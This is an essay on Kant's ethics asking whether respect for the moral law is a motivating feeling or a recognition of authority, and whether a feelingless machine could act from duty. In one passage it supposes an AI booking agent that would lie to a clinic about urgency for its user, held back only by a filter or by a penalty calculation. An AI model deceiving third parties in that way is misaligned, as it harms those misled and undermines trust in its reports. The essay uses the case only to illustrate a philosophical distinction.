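# Could a machine have respect for the moral law? Intellectualist and affectivist readings of Kant

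## Respect for the moral law in Kant's ethics

In the ethics of Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), respect for the moral law is the motive of a morally good action. The agent must do the right thing because it is right. Would a machine that did this also have to feel something? Kant's texts lend support to both answers. He calls respect (*Achtung*) a feeling, but he also describes it as the consciousness that one's will stands under a law. A machine could perhaps have this consciousness without any feelings, so it matters whether the feeling or the consciousness moves the agent. Scholars have long argued about this in the human case.

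### The moral law and action from duty

The moral law is Kant's supreme principle of morality, and it serves as a test of maxims, the principles on which people act. An example of a maxim is "when I need money, I will borrow it and promise falsely to pay it back". In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant asks whether you can also will that your maxim should become a universal law. The lying promise fails this test because if everyone in difficulty made promises without meaning to keep them, nobody would believe a promise, and lying would no longer get anyone a loan. For beings with temptations, the moral law takes the form of a command, the categorical imperative, to act only on principles that they can will as universal laws. The command holds whatever the agent wants. Kant adds that it holds for every rational being, not only for humans, so the question about machines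 is a fair one to ask of his theory.

In human beings, inclination competes with the moral law. An inclination is a habitual desire, such as a taste for comfort or a wish for admiration. It rests on what Kant calls sensibility, which here means the capacity for pleasure and displeasure. Some inclinations are selfish and some are kind, but on Kant's view neither sort can give an action moral worth.

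Kant argues for this with examples. A merchant charges every customer the same price, so that even a child can buy from him safely. This is honest, but it is also good for business, and the merchant may have no other reason for it. He acts *in conformity with duty*, which means doing the right thing for whatever reason. Acting *from duty* means doing it because it is right. Kant then turns to a kinder motive, the enjoyment some people take in making others happy. He imagines one of them so overcome by grief that the suffering of others no longer moves him. The man still helps because he ought to, and Kant says his help then has moral worth for the first time. The example leaves open whether the man has lost all feeling, or only the feelings that belong to inclination, such as sympathy.

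A third case comes from Kant's later *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), which describes someone who has wronged another person and who alone knows it (5:161). (Scholars cite Kant by volume and page of the Prussian Academy edition.) Vanity, self-interest and a dislike of the injured party, which Kant allows may be understandable, incline him not to confess. He confesses anyway and offers to make up for the wrong. He cannot be acting to protect his reputation, as the merchant might, because nobody else knows what he did, or out of affection, because he dislikes the man. The remaining motive is the thought that he owes the man a confession and amends.

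### A feeling that reason produces

Kant developed his account of that thought from a theory he came to reject, in which the British philosophers Shaftesbury and Hutcheson traced moral judgement to a "moral sense". Kolomý (2022), in *Kant on Moral Feeling and Respect*, explains that Kant took Hutcheson to mean that we count an action virtuous because it pleases us. The younger Kant had some sympathy with this view. Ware (2014), in *Kant on Moral Sensibility and Moral Motivation*, reports that Kant praised Hutcheson in an essay of 1762, but by about 1770 held instead that the judgement comes first and the feeling follows from it.

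Kant did not drop moral feeling altogether. In lectures of the mid-1770s he told his students that a person who judges an action to be morally good is still a long way from doing it, and that moral feeling is what we have when the judgement moves us to act. He did not know how a judgement could have such power, and Ware quotes him as saying that understanding this would be "the philosopher's stone".

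In the *Groundwork* the feeling has become respect, and Kant defines duty as the necessity of an action from respect for the law (4:400). He anticipated the charge that he was hiding behind an obscure feeling and replied to it in a much-discussed footnote (4:401).

In the footnote, Kant grants that respect is a feeling, but says that we produce it in ourselves by means of a concept of reason. Other feelings come from the way things affect us, as when a barking dog frightens us or a good meal pleases us. Goy, in *Immanuel Kant on the Moral Feeling of Respect*, calls respect "self-wrought" for this reason. The confessing man's respect comes from grasping that he is under an obligation, not from anything the injured party does to him, since the injured party does not know about the wrong.

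Kant also holds that respect is an effect of the law on the person, not the cause of the law. We feel respect because we see that we have duties, so a man who felt nothing would still have a duty to confess.

Kant adds in the footnote that respect has something in common with both fear and inclination, though it is neither. It is like fear because we are subject to the law regardless of our self-love, and like inclination because we impose the law on ourselves through our own reason. The confessing man finds the demand unwelcome and cannot bargain his way out of it, but nobody is threatening him, and he makes the demand of himself.

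Kant calls respect a feeling, but a few lines later he seems to describe it as knowledge about oneself. To recognize something as a law for me, he writes, is to recognize it with respect, and this "signifies merely the consciousness of the subjection of my will to a law".

### What the law does to a person with inclinations

Three years later Kant gave the subject a whole chapter of the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:71–89), on the incentive (*Triebfeder*) of morality. An incentive is what moves a will to act, as distinct from what makes the action right. Translators disagree on the word, and older English versions use "motive" or "drive". Only a being that might fail to do right needs an incentive. A holy will has no inclinations against the law, so it does right without any command.

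Kant says at 5:72 that human reason cannot explain how a law can move a will directly, and that this is the same problem as how a free will is possible. He undertakes to show only what the law, as an incentive, "effects (or, to put it better, must effect) in the mind", in the translation that Kolomý quotes. He had already said in the *Groundwork* (4:460) that we cannot see how a mere thought, with nothing sensible in it, produces pleasure or displeasure. Ware explains that, for Kant, we know causes only within possible experience, and here the cause lies outside it. For the same reason, a sceptic cannot show that such causation is impossible. Kant therefore describes what happens in a being whom the law already moves, but offers no mechanism that an engineer could look for inside a computer.

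That description has several stages. In each, the law affects a person through his recognition of it, meaning that he takes it to have authority over all his other aims.

The law first limits self-love, which Ware (2020), in *Self-Love and Self-Conceit*, defines as a tendency to satisfy our own needs and inclinations. There is nothing wrong with this tendency, and the law allows it within bounds. The man with the secret may still care about his money and his good name, as long as he does not neglect his duty in order to keep them.

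Kant says that the moral law strikes down self-conceit (5:73), the tendency to treat one's own inclinations as if they had the authority of law. On his account, our wants press forward first, as though they made up our entire self, and self-love turns into self-conceit when it claims to lay down the law unconditionally. A man who would rather not confess shows self-love. He becomes self-conceited if he thinks that his reluctance settles the question, or that someone he dislikes so much can have no claim on him. The law can restrict self-love and leave some of it in place. But self-conceit puts one's inclinations in the law's own position, so recognizing the law means giving up self-conceit entirely.

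Losing self-conceit is humiliating, and Kant thinks he can prove that this loss must involve a feeling. All inclinations rest on feeling, so whatever checks them must affect feeling. The law thwarts the inclinations that make up self-love, so its effect is displeasure. Kant concludes that respect is the only feeling whose necessity we can know a priori, meaning independently of experience. The proof assumes a being that already has inclinations, so it doesn't show that recognizing the law would produce a feeling in a being without them.

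For Kant, respect for a person is respect for the moral law that the person exemplifies. He writes that "my mind bows whether I choose it or not" before a humble man in whom he sees more uprightness than in himself. The man's example shows him a law and proves that people can keep it. Kant adds that we may hide this respect but cannot help feeling it, and that we feel it so unwillingly that we look for some fault in the good man to lighten the burden.

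The last stage is esteem. Kant argues that whatever reduces the obstacles to an activity furthers that activity. Self-conceit was an obstacle to acting on the law, so its removal gives the law relatively more weight in the person's judgement, as one pan of a balance sinks when someone lifts a weight from the other. The event that lowers the person's opinion of himself therefore also raises his esteem for the law. Some of that esteem extends to himself, because he sees that the constraint comes from his own reason and finds something elevating in it. Kant calls this self-approbation (5:81). In the confession case, too, the man who sets aside vanity and dislike becomes conscious that he can be independent of his inclinations, and Kant thinks this respect for himself makes him more receptive to the law.

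The displeasure and the pleasure together make up the felt effect of recognition, but not everyone who feels one feels the other. Kolomý distinguishes the feeling of respect, which even "the boldest evildoer" has, from the contentment that comes only to someone who has actually let the law determine his choice. Kant conflates the two in the chapter. A man who knew that he ought to confess but kept quiet would feel respect without contentment, so feeling respect does not prove that someone has acted from it.

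Kant says that respect presupposes sensibility because it is an effect on feeling, so we cannot attribute it to a supreme being or to any being free from all sensibility (5:76). A supreme being does not need respect, since it has no inclinations for respect to overcome. Kant did not consider a being that has no sensibility but can still act wrongly.

### Is the incentive the law or the feeling?

It is still unclear what finally moves the confessing man. Singleton, in *Kant's Account of Respect*, explains that Kant uses "respect" for both a feeling, which has a painful and a positive side, and a cognitive state, the consciousness of the law. In the chapter on incentives, Kant sometimes credits the feeling with moving the agent and sometimes the consciousness of the law.

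The chapter on motives in the *Critique of Practical Reason* opens by saying that what is essential to the moral worth of actions is that the law should determine the will directly. At 5:79 Kant repeats that "in a morally good will the law itself must be the motive". Taken alone, these sentences give the feeling of respect no role in moral motivation. Yet at 5:75 he says that the law produces a feeling that helps the law to influence the will. At 5:76 he says that this feeling does not serve for judging actions or for grounding the law, but merely as a motive for making the law one's maxim. At 5:78 he calls respect "the only and the undoubted moral motive", and in the same sentence he calls it a feeling. He also says that respect is not a motive to morality but morality itself, considered subjectively as a motive, which seems to reject the choice between the law and the feeling.

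The constant presence of the feeling does little to show that it contributes to action, because a feeling can be present without affecting what someone does. Ware gives the example of a driver who wants to speed but sees a police officer and slows down. Holding back is mildly unpleasant, but the driver slowed down to avoid a fine, and the displeasure came after he had made up his mind. The humiliation of the man who confesses could be like that. If so, the law's authority had determined his decision before he felt anything, and we would need some other reason to think that the feeling contributes. Kant's talk of removing a counterweight suggests that it does, though he places the change of weight "in the judgement of reason", which can be read as describing a change of mind in which feeling has no part.

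Ware credits two papers with driving the present debate, Andrews Reath's "Kant's Theory of Moral Sensibility" and Richard McCarty's "Kantian Moral Motivation". Reath and McCarty agree that there is a feeling of respect and that recognition of the law comes before it, but they take opposite sides on whether the feeling helps motivate the action. On the *intellectualist reading*, recognition of the law's authority is enough to move the agent, and the feeling plays no part in motivation. On the *affectivist reading*, recognition moves the agent only through the feeling it produces. Some interpreters decline to choose between the two. Noller (2025), for example, argues in *Kant on Respect (Achtung)* that both readings are true.

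## The intellectualist reading: respect as recognition of authority

On the intellectualist reading, the man with the secret confesses because he recognizes that he owes a confession. He may find this humbling at first and elevating afterwards, but neither feeling makes him act. Reath gave the reading its best-known form in a 1989 paper. He distinguished two sides of respect, the recognition of the law's authority and the feeling it produces in our sensibility, and argued that only the recognition motivates. He first called the motivating side "intellectual", but changed this to "practical" in the version published in a 2006 book, which Ware quotes.

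Someone could know what the moral law commands and care no more about it than about the rules of a club he has never joined. Intellectualists do not think this kind of knowledge moves anyone, because it falls short of recognizing the law's authority.

Henry Allison defended a similar view in *Kant's Theory of Freedom* (1990). Esteves (2024), in *O valor posicional do respeito na Crítica da Razão Prática*, reports that Allison repeated it in a 2011 book, and accuses him of contradicting himself. Allison says that respect leads people to do their duty, but also that consciousness of the law, not the feeling of respect, moves them. These claims contradict each other only if "respect" always means the feeling, which intellectualists deny.

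The reading appeals partly because it makes morality independent of what people happen to feel. Thomas Nagel admired Kant for seeking this independence, but suspected in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that Kant had compromised it by bringing in a moral feeling. If people need a feeling before they can act on an obligation, someone might recognize the obligation but lack the feeling, and so have no motive to fulfil it. Sytsma replies in *The Role of Achtung in Kant's Moral Theory* that, for Kant, anyone who recognizes an obligation already has a motive to fulfil it, although they may still fail to do so.

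### By-product or component?

Intellectualists agree that the feeling does not motivate moral action, but they disagree about how closely it belongs to respect. Sytsma calls it "the epiphenomenon of moral motivation", meaning a by-product that has no influence on the process that produces it. She thinks every being with both reason and a sensuous nature must have the feeling when it recognizes a moral command, but she notes that reason moves a holy will without any pain or feeling of respect. According to Esteves, Robert Wolff and Ralph Walker go further and discard the feeling altogether, as a leftover from Kant's early sympathy with the moral-sense theory.

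Reath describes respect as having two sides, which suggests a closer connection between the feeling and the recognition of the law's authority. If the feeling is one side of respect, a being without it would lack part of what Kant means by "respect", even though that part never moves anyone to act.

Whether the feeling is a by-product or a component of respect hardly matters for human beings, who have the feeling either way, but it does matter for a machine that has no feelings. Such a machine could have the complete moral motive if the feeling is only a by-product. If the feeling is a component, the machine could have everything that moves a good person to act and still lack respect.

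### Freedom, authority and timing

The main argument for the intellectualist reading concerns freedom. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant writes that no incentive can determine a free will to act unless the person has taken it up into his maxim (6:24). Allison named this the Incorporation Thesis. In the confession case, vanity makes silence attractive to the man, but it cannot keep him silent by itself. He must first make it his principle to hide the truth whenever it would embarrass him. The moral motive likewise moves him only if he adopts it.

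Intellectualists argue that respect cannot move people by being a strong feeling. If it did, the man's respect would pull him towards confessing, his vanity and dislike would pull him towards silence, and the stronger side would win, leaving him nothing to decide. They conclude that respect has to offer him something he can adopt as a principle, and the authority of the law is suited to that role.

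This argument works well against the idea that respect simply overpowers other feelings. It is weaker against the general claim that feeling motivates, because the incentive a person adopts might itself be a feeling. Sargentis (2012), in *Moral Motivation in Kant*, accepts the Incorporation Thesis but is still an affectivist. He holds that respect never moves anyone automatically but can move a person without help from any other incentive. Kant also says that impulses can affect human choice without determining it (6:213). He does not explain how, but the remark leaves room for a feeling that influences a choice without settling it.

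Reath also appeals to Kant's imagery. He observes that Kant's mechanical images of weights and resistances occur in discussions of a struggle for authority, where the law opposes a claim. A court rejects a man's claim to his neighbour's field by finding that he never had a right to it, not by pushing harder than he does. He may want the field as much as before, but that has no bearing on the case. On Reath's view, the law defeats self-conceit in a similar way. The man with the secret may be as reluctant as ever to confess, but he no longer thinks his reluctance entitles him to keep quiet.

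Ware agrees that legal and political images dominate the chapter, but he believes that feeling helps to motivate moral action. These views are consistent because the images concern how the law defeats self-conceit, and a person who has given up a false claim still has to do his duty. Recognition may be what moves him to do it, but the imagery alone doesn't establish that.

Intellectualists also argue that the feeling of respect comes too late to determine the will. Sargentis quotes Reath as saying that the feeling follows from the determination of the will by the law, and a cause cannot come after its effect. Ware's driver, for example, would still have slowed down for the police officer if he had not minded holding back. Intellectualists can say that the man with the secret would likewise have confessed without feeling humiliated, since he would still have recognized that he owed a confession.

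However, the feeling of respect may arise earlier than this comparison suggests. Kant thinks that even a hardened wrongdoer feels respect, so the feeling can't depend on having decided to do right. It must come with the recognition of the law, before the person has chosen whether to act on it, which is early enough to influence the choice. Sargentis similarly divides moral motivation into two phases. In the first, the law acts on the will and produces the feeling, and in the second, the feeling moves the person to act. Even if the feeling arises too late to play a part in the first phase, it can still play a part in the second.

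The driver's displeasure also differs from respect in that it doesn't encourage him to slow down, whereas esteem for the law encourages a person to obey it. Ware uses the driver to raise a worry about moral feeling. He later answers it by arguing that the pleasure of self-respect is suited to motivate people because it comes from their awareness of themselves as rational beings.

Sytsma argues against any account that places a feeling between the law and the action. Kant says that the law determines the will immediately, and she argues that it would not do so if it first had to cause respect, which then caused the action. This argument stays close to Kant's words, but it depends on what "immediately" excludes. Kant certainly means to exclude motives from outside the law, such as hope of a reward or affection for the injured party, but he may not mean to exclude a feeling that comes from the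 law itself.

### The passages at 5:75 and 5:79

Two sentences in Kant's chapter on incentives are the hardest for intellectualists to explain. At 5:75 he says that the law influences a person's sensibility and brings about a feeling "conducive to the influence of the law upon the will". Ware asks why Kant would write this if recognition were enough to move us. At 5:79 Kant says that the law weakens the hold of the inclinations by humiliating self-conceit, and that we must therefore regard respect as "the incentive to compliance with the law".

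Intellectualists have a reasonable answer to the sentence at 5:79. Kant says there that the law does the weakening, and he describes respect as its indirect effect on feeling. We can take him to mean that once the law has discredited self-conceit, people face fewer obstacles to acting on what they recognize. Sytsma also explains why Kant calls respect an incentive. Kant wants to deny that self-interest or sympathy can give an action moral worth, and respect is how human beings experience the law as motivating them. Being moved by the law and acting out of respect would then be the same event, described first in terms of reason and then as the person experiences it.

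The answer works less well at 5:75, where Kant says that the feeling itself is of help. The intellectualists' best reply comes from Esteves, although he rejects both their reading and the affectivist one. He points out that Kant is discussing the incentive of a moral *disposition*, a person's settled character, at 5:75 and mentions maxims for the whole conduct of life at 5:79. Kant doesn't say in either place that the feeling prompts particular actions. Esteves concludes that respect leads people, over time and with relapses, to make the law their highest standard of judgement, and that consciousness of the law then moves them to act on each occasion. If he is right, the man with the secret needs no surge of feeling on the day he confesses, though a feeling helped make him someone who takes the law seriously.

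This reply defends the intellectualist reading for single actions, but the feeling still motivates people to adopt the law as their standard. A machine without feelings would need some other way to adopt it. Esteves argues that something analogous to the feeling of respect must be present in every rational creature. An intellectualist who holds that recognition is enough both for adopting the law and for single actions has no equally good explanation of the sentence at 5:75, which remains the best single piece of evidence against the reading.

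Ware's broader objection concerns the position of the chapter on incentives in the *Critique of Practical Reason*. By the time Kant reaches it, he already assumes that the law determines the will in the judgement of reason. He still has to explain how the law can become an incentive for beings like us, and if recognition were the whole answer, there would be little left to explain. Esteves likewise wonders why Kant would devote a long chapter to a by-product. Sytsma replies that without the chapter Kant's psychology of morality would be incomplete, because he would not have described what the law does to human beings while it moves them. Kant's statement of his task at 5:72 supports her, since he takes it for granted there that the law is an incentive. The chapter's position is therefore only a weak objection to the intellectualist reading.

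Ware also objects that Reath discusses only the unpleasant side of the feeling and neglects self-approbation. Allison includes self-approbation and follows Kant in tracing it to the fact that our own reason imposes the constraint. Ware finds this incomplete because Allison does not explain how a humiliating experience leads to an uplifting one.

An intellectualist can accept Allison's account and add that a man who confessed in order to enjoy approving of himself would be acting for the sake of pleasure, much as the merchant is honest for the sake of profit. This is a fair point, but it does not show that the pleasure has no influence. Self-approbation might help to move a person without being his goal, just as anger makes people shout even though hardly anyone shouts in order to feel angry.

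Reath does not appear to have changed his position since. His entry on incentives in *The Cambridge Kant Lexicon* (2021) defines an incentive as "a psychological state of a subject that is a source of action". This definition fits his earlier view and is not a concession to the affectivists, because recognizing a law is a psychological state, just as a feeling is. It only requires him to say that the incentive is people's recognition of the law and not the law itself, which is not a psychological state.

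### What a machine would need

If recognition is enough, a machine could act from the moral motive as long as it had a will that acts on principles and recognized the moral law as overriding.

The first condition already excludes most machines. A thermostat behaves in accordance with a rule but has no conception of it. Kant's agents act on maxims that they can examine and give up, so a machine would have to represent a principle to itself and act because of it. Whether it could adopt the principle freely, in Kant's sense, is a separate question. The roboticist Alan Winfield denies that robots have a will of this kind. In his contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), he writes that robots have no intentions, and that the good intentions behind their behaviour are those of their designers.

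*Artificial Persons* (2026) is more optimistic about future systems. It argues that an AI without sentience could in principle have the two "moral powers" that the political philosopher John Rawls ascribed to persons, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. For Rawls, a sense of justice includes the ability to act from principles of justice, so a system that had one would meet much of the first condition. But Rawls designed his idea of a person for political purposes, so that people could accept it whatever their deeper views about the mind. Showing that a system is a person in his sense would therefore not settle Kant's question about what moves the will.

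The second condition concerns the moral law's place among the machine's aims. Suppose an AI agent books medical appointments for its user. It could get an earlier appointment by falsely telling the clinic that the case is urgent, but it tells the truth. It may do so only because a filter blocks false statements before they reach the clinic, in which case the agent may even have chosen to lie. Or it may have judged that a penalty for dishonesty outweighed the benefit of lying. Then it has treated honesty as one aim among others, and it would lie if enough were at stake for the user.

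To meet the condition, the agent would have to reject the lie because of the principle behind it. If everyone claimed urgency whenever it got them an earlier appointment, clinics would stop believing such claims. The agent would also have to treat this as a decisive reason not to lie, however much its user stood to gain. The clinic hears the same true statement in all three cases. The agent acts from duty only in the last case, and the description of that case includes no feeling.

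Erica Neely, a philosopher and another contributor to the joint paper, concludes that an AI could be "a Kantian ethical agent" whether or not it can feel. She is answering van Wynsberghe and Robbins, two critics of moral machines, who argued that calling a machine a moral agent invites people to believe that it cares about them or has feelings. Neely replies that most ethical theories rest on principles and do not require an agent who can feel. She thinks Kant's theory suits AI particularly well because it applies to all rational beings and depends only on rationality.

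*Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018) makes a similar case at greater length for business firms. It argues that a firm can give itself universalizable principles and act out of respect for the law without phenomenal consciousness, that is, without there being anything it is like to be the firm. A firm or a machine without consciousness might still have feelings in a functional sense, if it had states that play the causal role of feelings although nobody experiences them. Neely goes further in one way, saying that the ability to feel is not needed and making no exception for functional feelings.

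Neely is right that Kant's law applies to all rational beings, but it does not follow that recognizing the law is enough to move all of them. An affectivist could say that an unfeeling machine is subject to the law but cannot act from it. To rule this out, Neely needs the version of the intellectualist reading on which the feeling is a by-product. The feeling is then only an effect of recognition in beings with sensibility, so a machine without sensibility could lack it and still have the whole moral motive.

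If the feeling is a component of respect, Neely's claim becomes harder to defend. The booking agent could tell the truth for the same reason a good person would and still not have respect. Neely could answer that a Kantian agent needs only the motivating side of respect. But respect is part of Kant's definition of duty, so she would have to explain how an agent that cannot have respect can act from duty.

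## The affectivist reading: respect as a feeling that moves the will

On the affectivist reading, the man with the secret sees that he owes a confession, which makes him feel respect for the law, and this feeling helps move him to confess. Without it, he would know what he ought to do but stay silent. For a long time few interpreters accepted this reading, because they thought Kant's rationalism left no room for feelings in moral action. Michael Walschots reports that scholars now largely accept it. At first they mainly argued that feeling plays some part in moral motivation, and more recently they have tried to explain how.

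Kant distinguished what makes an action right from what gets a person to do it, but the older view confused the two. In lectures that Sargentis quotes, Kant placed the principle by which we judge actions in the understanding, and the principle that impels us to act in the heart. His rationalism means that no feeling can justify the moral law, but feelings may still help people to obey it. Affectivists can therefore agree with intellectualists that the law gets its authority from reason alone.

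### A force that competes with inclination

McCarty, who named both readings, starts his own version from the fact that people often judge an action to be right and then don't do it. Like Sargentis, he divides moral motivation into two stages (Tizzard 2017, *Sense-Dependent Rationalism*). First the law determines the will, and then the feeling that follows determines whether the person chooses to act accordingly. The law has the same authority on every occasion, but the feeling varies in strength and competes with other motives. Two men with the same secret might both recognize that they ought to confess, but only the one whose respect was stronger than his vanity would do so.

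This gives McCarty a simple explanation of moral weakness. The man who keeps quiet may sincerely accept the law but feel too little respect for it at the time. Allison can't say this, because he holds that people act only on incentives they have adopted. Tizzard reports that Allison attributes weakness to self-deception: the weak man was never fully committed to the law, and he calls himself weak to avoid admitting it. That is surely true of some people, but it is hard to believe of everyone who has failed to do what they thought right.

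Melissa Zinkin traces the language of force to Kant's 1763 essay on negative magnitudes. A negative magnitude, for Kant, is a real quantity that cancels another, as a debt cancels a credit, rather than a mere absence. Sargentis reports that Zinkin takes the will to be a force of this kind. This helps explain Kant's claim that removing an obstacle to the law also furthers it. If self-conceit and respect are opposing forces, whatever weakens self-conceit leaves the law with more influence. Humiliation and esteem would then be two descriptions of the same change. Zinkin aims to show that respect can be a feeling without being separate from the use of reason.

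Kant held that the mind has three basic capacities, for cognition, feeling and desire, and that none derives from another (5:177). Talk of forces makes it easy to confuse feeling with desire. Lewis White Beck, for example, found two factors in every act of will, a recognition of what we ought to do and a want that supplies the drive, and he counted the moral incentive as part of the want. Kant used "desire" more narrowly than we do. In his sense, someone who desires a thing is already setting about getting it, and a desire that leads to no action is only a wish. So a man who feels respect and keeps quiet has the feeling without the desire, and affectivists need to explain how the feeling leads to the desire.

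### From feeling to desire

Patrick Frierson looks to Kant's empirical psychology to explain how respect moves the will. In *Kant's Empirical Account of Human Action*, Frierson (2005) reconstructs that psychology from Kant's lectures and his writings on anthropology. A cognition causes a feeling, the feeling causes a desire, and the desire leads to action. For example, seeing a stranger drink coffee reminds you how much you enjoyed your last cup, and the pleasure makes you want one now. Moral action has the same structure, but the cognition is the thought of the moral law and the feeling is respect.

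On Frierson's account, each of these steps is an efficient cause, so its effect has to follow. He quotes Kant's remark in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that if we could investigate all the appearances, we could predict every human action with certainty. In a review of McCarty's *Kant's Theory of Action* (2009), Frierson finds a similar determinism in the book.

Determinism seems to leave the man with the secret no choice, but Frierson answers that psychology offers only one of two points of view on what he does. In *Sentimiento kantiano*, Frierson defends the Kant scholar H. J. Paton's formula that respect is the cause of the action from one point of view and the law is its ground from another. A psychologist explaining why the man confessed would mention his respect, while the man himself, when deciding, would think only that he owed a confession. Frierson is thus an affectivist about the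 explanation of moral action, but many intellectualists could accept his description of moral deliberation.

Grenberg (2016) thinks this concedes too much. In *Response to Frierson's "Kantian Feeling"*, she argues that if feeling appears only in the psychologist's account, it belongs to a description of events and not of actions. She wants attention to what we feel to be central to deliberation. Frierson accepts that people can consider their feelings from a first-person perspective, as possible reasons to act, so he and Grenberg disagree mostly about how much the feeling should matter to someone deciding what to do.

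Walschots prefers a different kind of cause, one that leaves room for choice within the psychology itself. He traces Kant's term for an incentive to Alexander Baumgarten (1714–1762), whose *Metaphysics* Kant used as a textbook. Baumgarten called the grounds of a desire "incentives of the mind" and classed them as impelling causes. An impelling cause prompts an effect but, unlike an efficient cause, doesn't always bring it about. Someone deliberating weighs the impelling causes on each side and then, according to Baumgarten, necessarily chooses whatever seems best.

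Kant includes Baumgarten's Latin phrase *elater animi* in his definition of an incentive at 5:72. Walschots argues that Kant kept the idea of an impelling cause but changed the theory around it. Baumgarten's incentives are cognitions of something good, while Kant's are feelings. Kant also denies that we automatically choose the best-supported option. On this reading, the man with the secret necessarily feels respect when he recognizes the law, and that respect prompts him to confess. He desires to confess, in Kant's active sense, only if he chooses to follow the prompting.

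Walschots has a good argument for placing the choice between feeling and desire. Kant says that we become conscious of the law as soon as we form maxims, and that respect follows necessarily. If respect then necessitated the desire, everybody would do right. Yet Kant thinks that even a hardened scoundrel is aware of the law and can act against it. So the step that can fail must be the one from feeling to desire. This also answers the intellectualists' worry that a motivating feeling would leave people nothing to decide.

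The argument does not show that the incentive has to be a feeling, however. An intellectualist could say that recognition itself prompts the man, as a cognition does in Baumgarten, and that he then chooses whether to act on it. Walschots's evidence against this comes largely from student notes from Kant's lectures in 1782–83. According to the notes, Kant said that "we cannot be determined by mere representations of reason" and that pleasure comes before desire. Kant was more careful in the preface to the *Critique of Practical Reason*, where he says, in a passage that Ware quotes, that his definition of pleasure leaves open whether pleasure always precedes desire or sometimes only follows it (5:9n). The lecture notes support the affectivist reading, particularly when read with the sentence at 5:75, but a general rule that Kant left open in print can't settle the moral case by itself.

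### How humiliation leads to self-respect

Ware agrees with McCarty that recognition is not enough to move us, but he thinks the image of competing forces leaves out the agent's point of view. An observer might say that the man's respect outweighed his vanity, but the man himself doesn't wait to see which feeling is stronger. He is trying to decide what to do, and the strength of a feeling isn't a reason for him to act on it. Ware adds that even an observer can say little about this contest, because its cause lies beyond possible experience.

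Ware thinks the real difficulty is how reason could produce a feeling of the right kind. If respect were only displeasure at not getting our way, it would be as irrelevant to acting from duty as the driver's displeasure was to his slowing down for the police officer.

To solve this, Ware first explains how self-conceit arises, comparing it to the illusion that makes the moon look bigger near the horizon. We feel the demands of inclination before those of reason, and we keep feeling them, so our own happiness looms large when we deliberate and we mistake its apparent size for authority. Recognizing the law means seeing through this illusion, which hurts in a different way from frustration. The man with the secret is frustrated because he will lose his good name if he confesses, but he is also humiliated because he has, of his own accord, been treating his good name as if nothing could override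 it.

The same discovery gives him a reason to think better of himself. He could give his inclinations the authority of law only because he is free to decide which principles to live by. When he blames himself for misusing this freedom, he becomes aware that he has it and can act independently of his inclinations. Ware concludes that humiliation and self-respect have the same object, the person's own rational nature, which is the connection Ware found missing in Allison. It also means that the pleasure of self-respect comes from the same awareness that makes the man confess.

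Ware admits that few people could remember an experience quite like this. He replies that Kant is trying to work out what recognizing the law must be like for any being with both reason and feeling, rather than generalizing from what people report. Kant's own example of the confession shows that ordinary experience can come close to it.

A harder problem is that a feeling can have the right object and still not move anyone to act. Someone who hears about the confession might admire the man's freedom, feel uplifted by the thought that he is free too, and still keep his own secrets. Ware shows that self-respect is a suitable motive, but he still needs the passages at 5:75 and 5:79 to show that it moves people. McCarty's point about strength is also still relevant, and he and Ware could both be right about the same feeling. People feel how hard it is to confess, and a man's self-respect may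 be too weak to get him through it.

### Is the motive outside the moral judgement?

Internalists about motivation think that a moral judgement moves us by itself, while externalists think that something else has to be added. Most interpreters count Kant as an internalist, but Sargentis argues that Kant's affectivism makes him an externalist. When the man judges that he ought to confess, he expresses a belief about what is right. The belief produces a feeling, but the feeling is a separate state, and Sargentis holds that it alone moves him.

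Sargentis finds the same structure in Kant's earlier work. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant wrote that without God and the hope of another world we would approve of morality but have no incentive to practise it. The incentive came from hope, which is not part of the moral judgement. Kant later dropped this account because a person who did right in the hope of happiness would not be autonomous. On Sargentis's reading, he gave hope's role to respect.

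For human beings, this externalism is mild. An ordinary externalist expects some people to sincerely judge that they ought to do something and yet have no motive to do it. Kant rules such people out, because he says that respect is inseparable from the thought of the law in every finite rational being (5:80). Sargentis takes his definition from Nagel, who asks whether moral truths guarantee a motive by themselves or need a further psychological state. Respect fits both descriptions, because it is a further state that always accompanies the thought of the law.

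Sargentis also overstates his case when he says that the force comes from the feeling alone. Elsewhere in the paper he describes recognition and feeling as two aspects of a single process, and if they are, it is hard to see how one of them could have all the force. He concedes that the two cooperate to some extent and that Kant's externalism is peculiar.

His thesis matters more for beings unlike us. Recognising the moral law always produces respect in human beings because they have sensibility. If a machine could make moral judgements without sensibility, those judgements would have nothing to act on and would not move it. A holy will does not need the feeling because nothing in it resists the law, but a machine with other aims might need it. Such a machine could know what is right and have no motive to do it, like the person whom ordinary externalists describe and whom Kant thought impossible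 among humans.

### Readings that refuse the choice

Some interpreters think the dispute is misconceived. DeWitt (2013), in *Respect for the Moral Law*, traces it to the assumption that feelings contain no thought. She reads Kant as holding that emotions are evaluative judgements that determine the will. On this reading, to take pleasure in something is to judge that it suits us. We judge ordinary pleasures by our own needs, but in respect we judge by the activity of reason. For example, a person might judge truthfulness good because everyone could will it as a law, and this judgement would move them to tell the truth. Respect can therefore be both a feeling and a rational motive.

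DeWitt accepts that, on her theory, any state that represents something as good and moves the agent is a feeling "whether or not it is felt". On her view, sensations often accompany human emotions but are not essential to them. Even God, who has no sensibility, acts from a feeling, which Kant calls love for the law.

Pinzan, in *The Feeling of Respect and Morality for the Finite Rational Being* (2024), objects that Kant denies respect is a judgement. At 5:76 Kant says that the feeling does not serve for judging actions, and in the *Metaphysics of Morals* he calls respect "a feeling of a special kind, not a judgment about an object" (6:402). DeWitt could reply that at 5:76 Kant may only mean that respect is not our standard of right and wrong, and that at 6:402 he is speaking of objects we would have a duty to bring about. The judgement she has in mind concerns how a principle suits the agent's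 own rational will, not whether an action is right or which objects we should bring about.

DeWitt has more trouble with the division between Kant's three capacities. Walschots objects that she turns feeling into a kind of cognition, and Tizzard points out that if feeling does the judging, it is hard to explain Kant's claim that reason produces respect. Like the affectivists, DeWitt says that a feeling moves the will, but what she calls a feeling is a judgement that nobody has to feel. An intellectualist could accept almost all of this under another name, so her theory is closer to intellectualism than to a third position.

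Pinzan stays closer to ordinary affectivism. He agrees with DeWitt that a feeling has cognitive content, but thinks it must also have an affective quality, or we could not tell it apart from a "cold" practical judgement. In his view, the content and the quality move the agent together. Like Dieter Schönecker, he also holds that the feeling helps us know that the law binds us.

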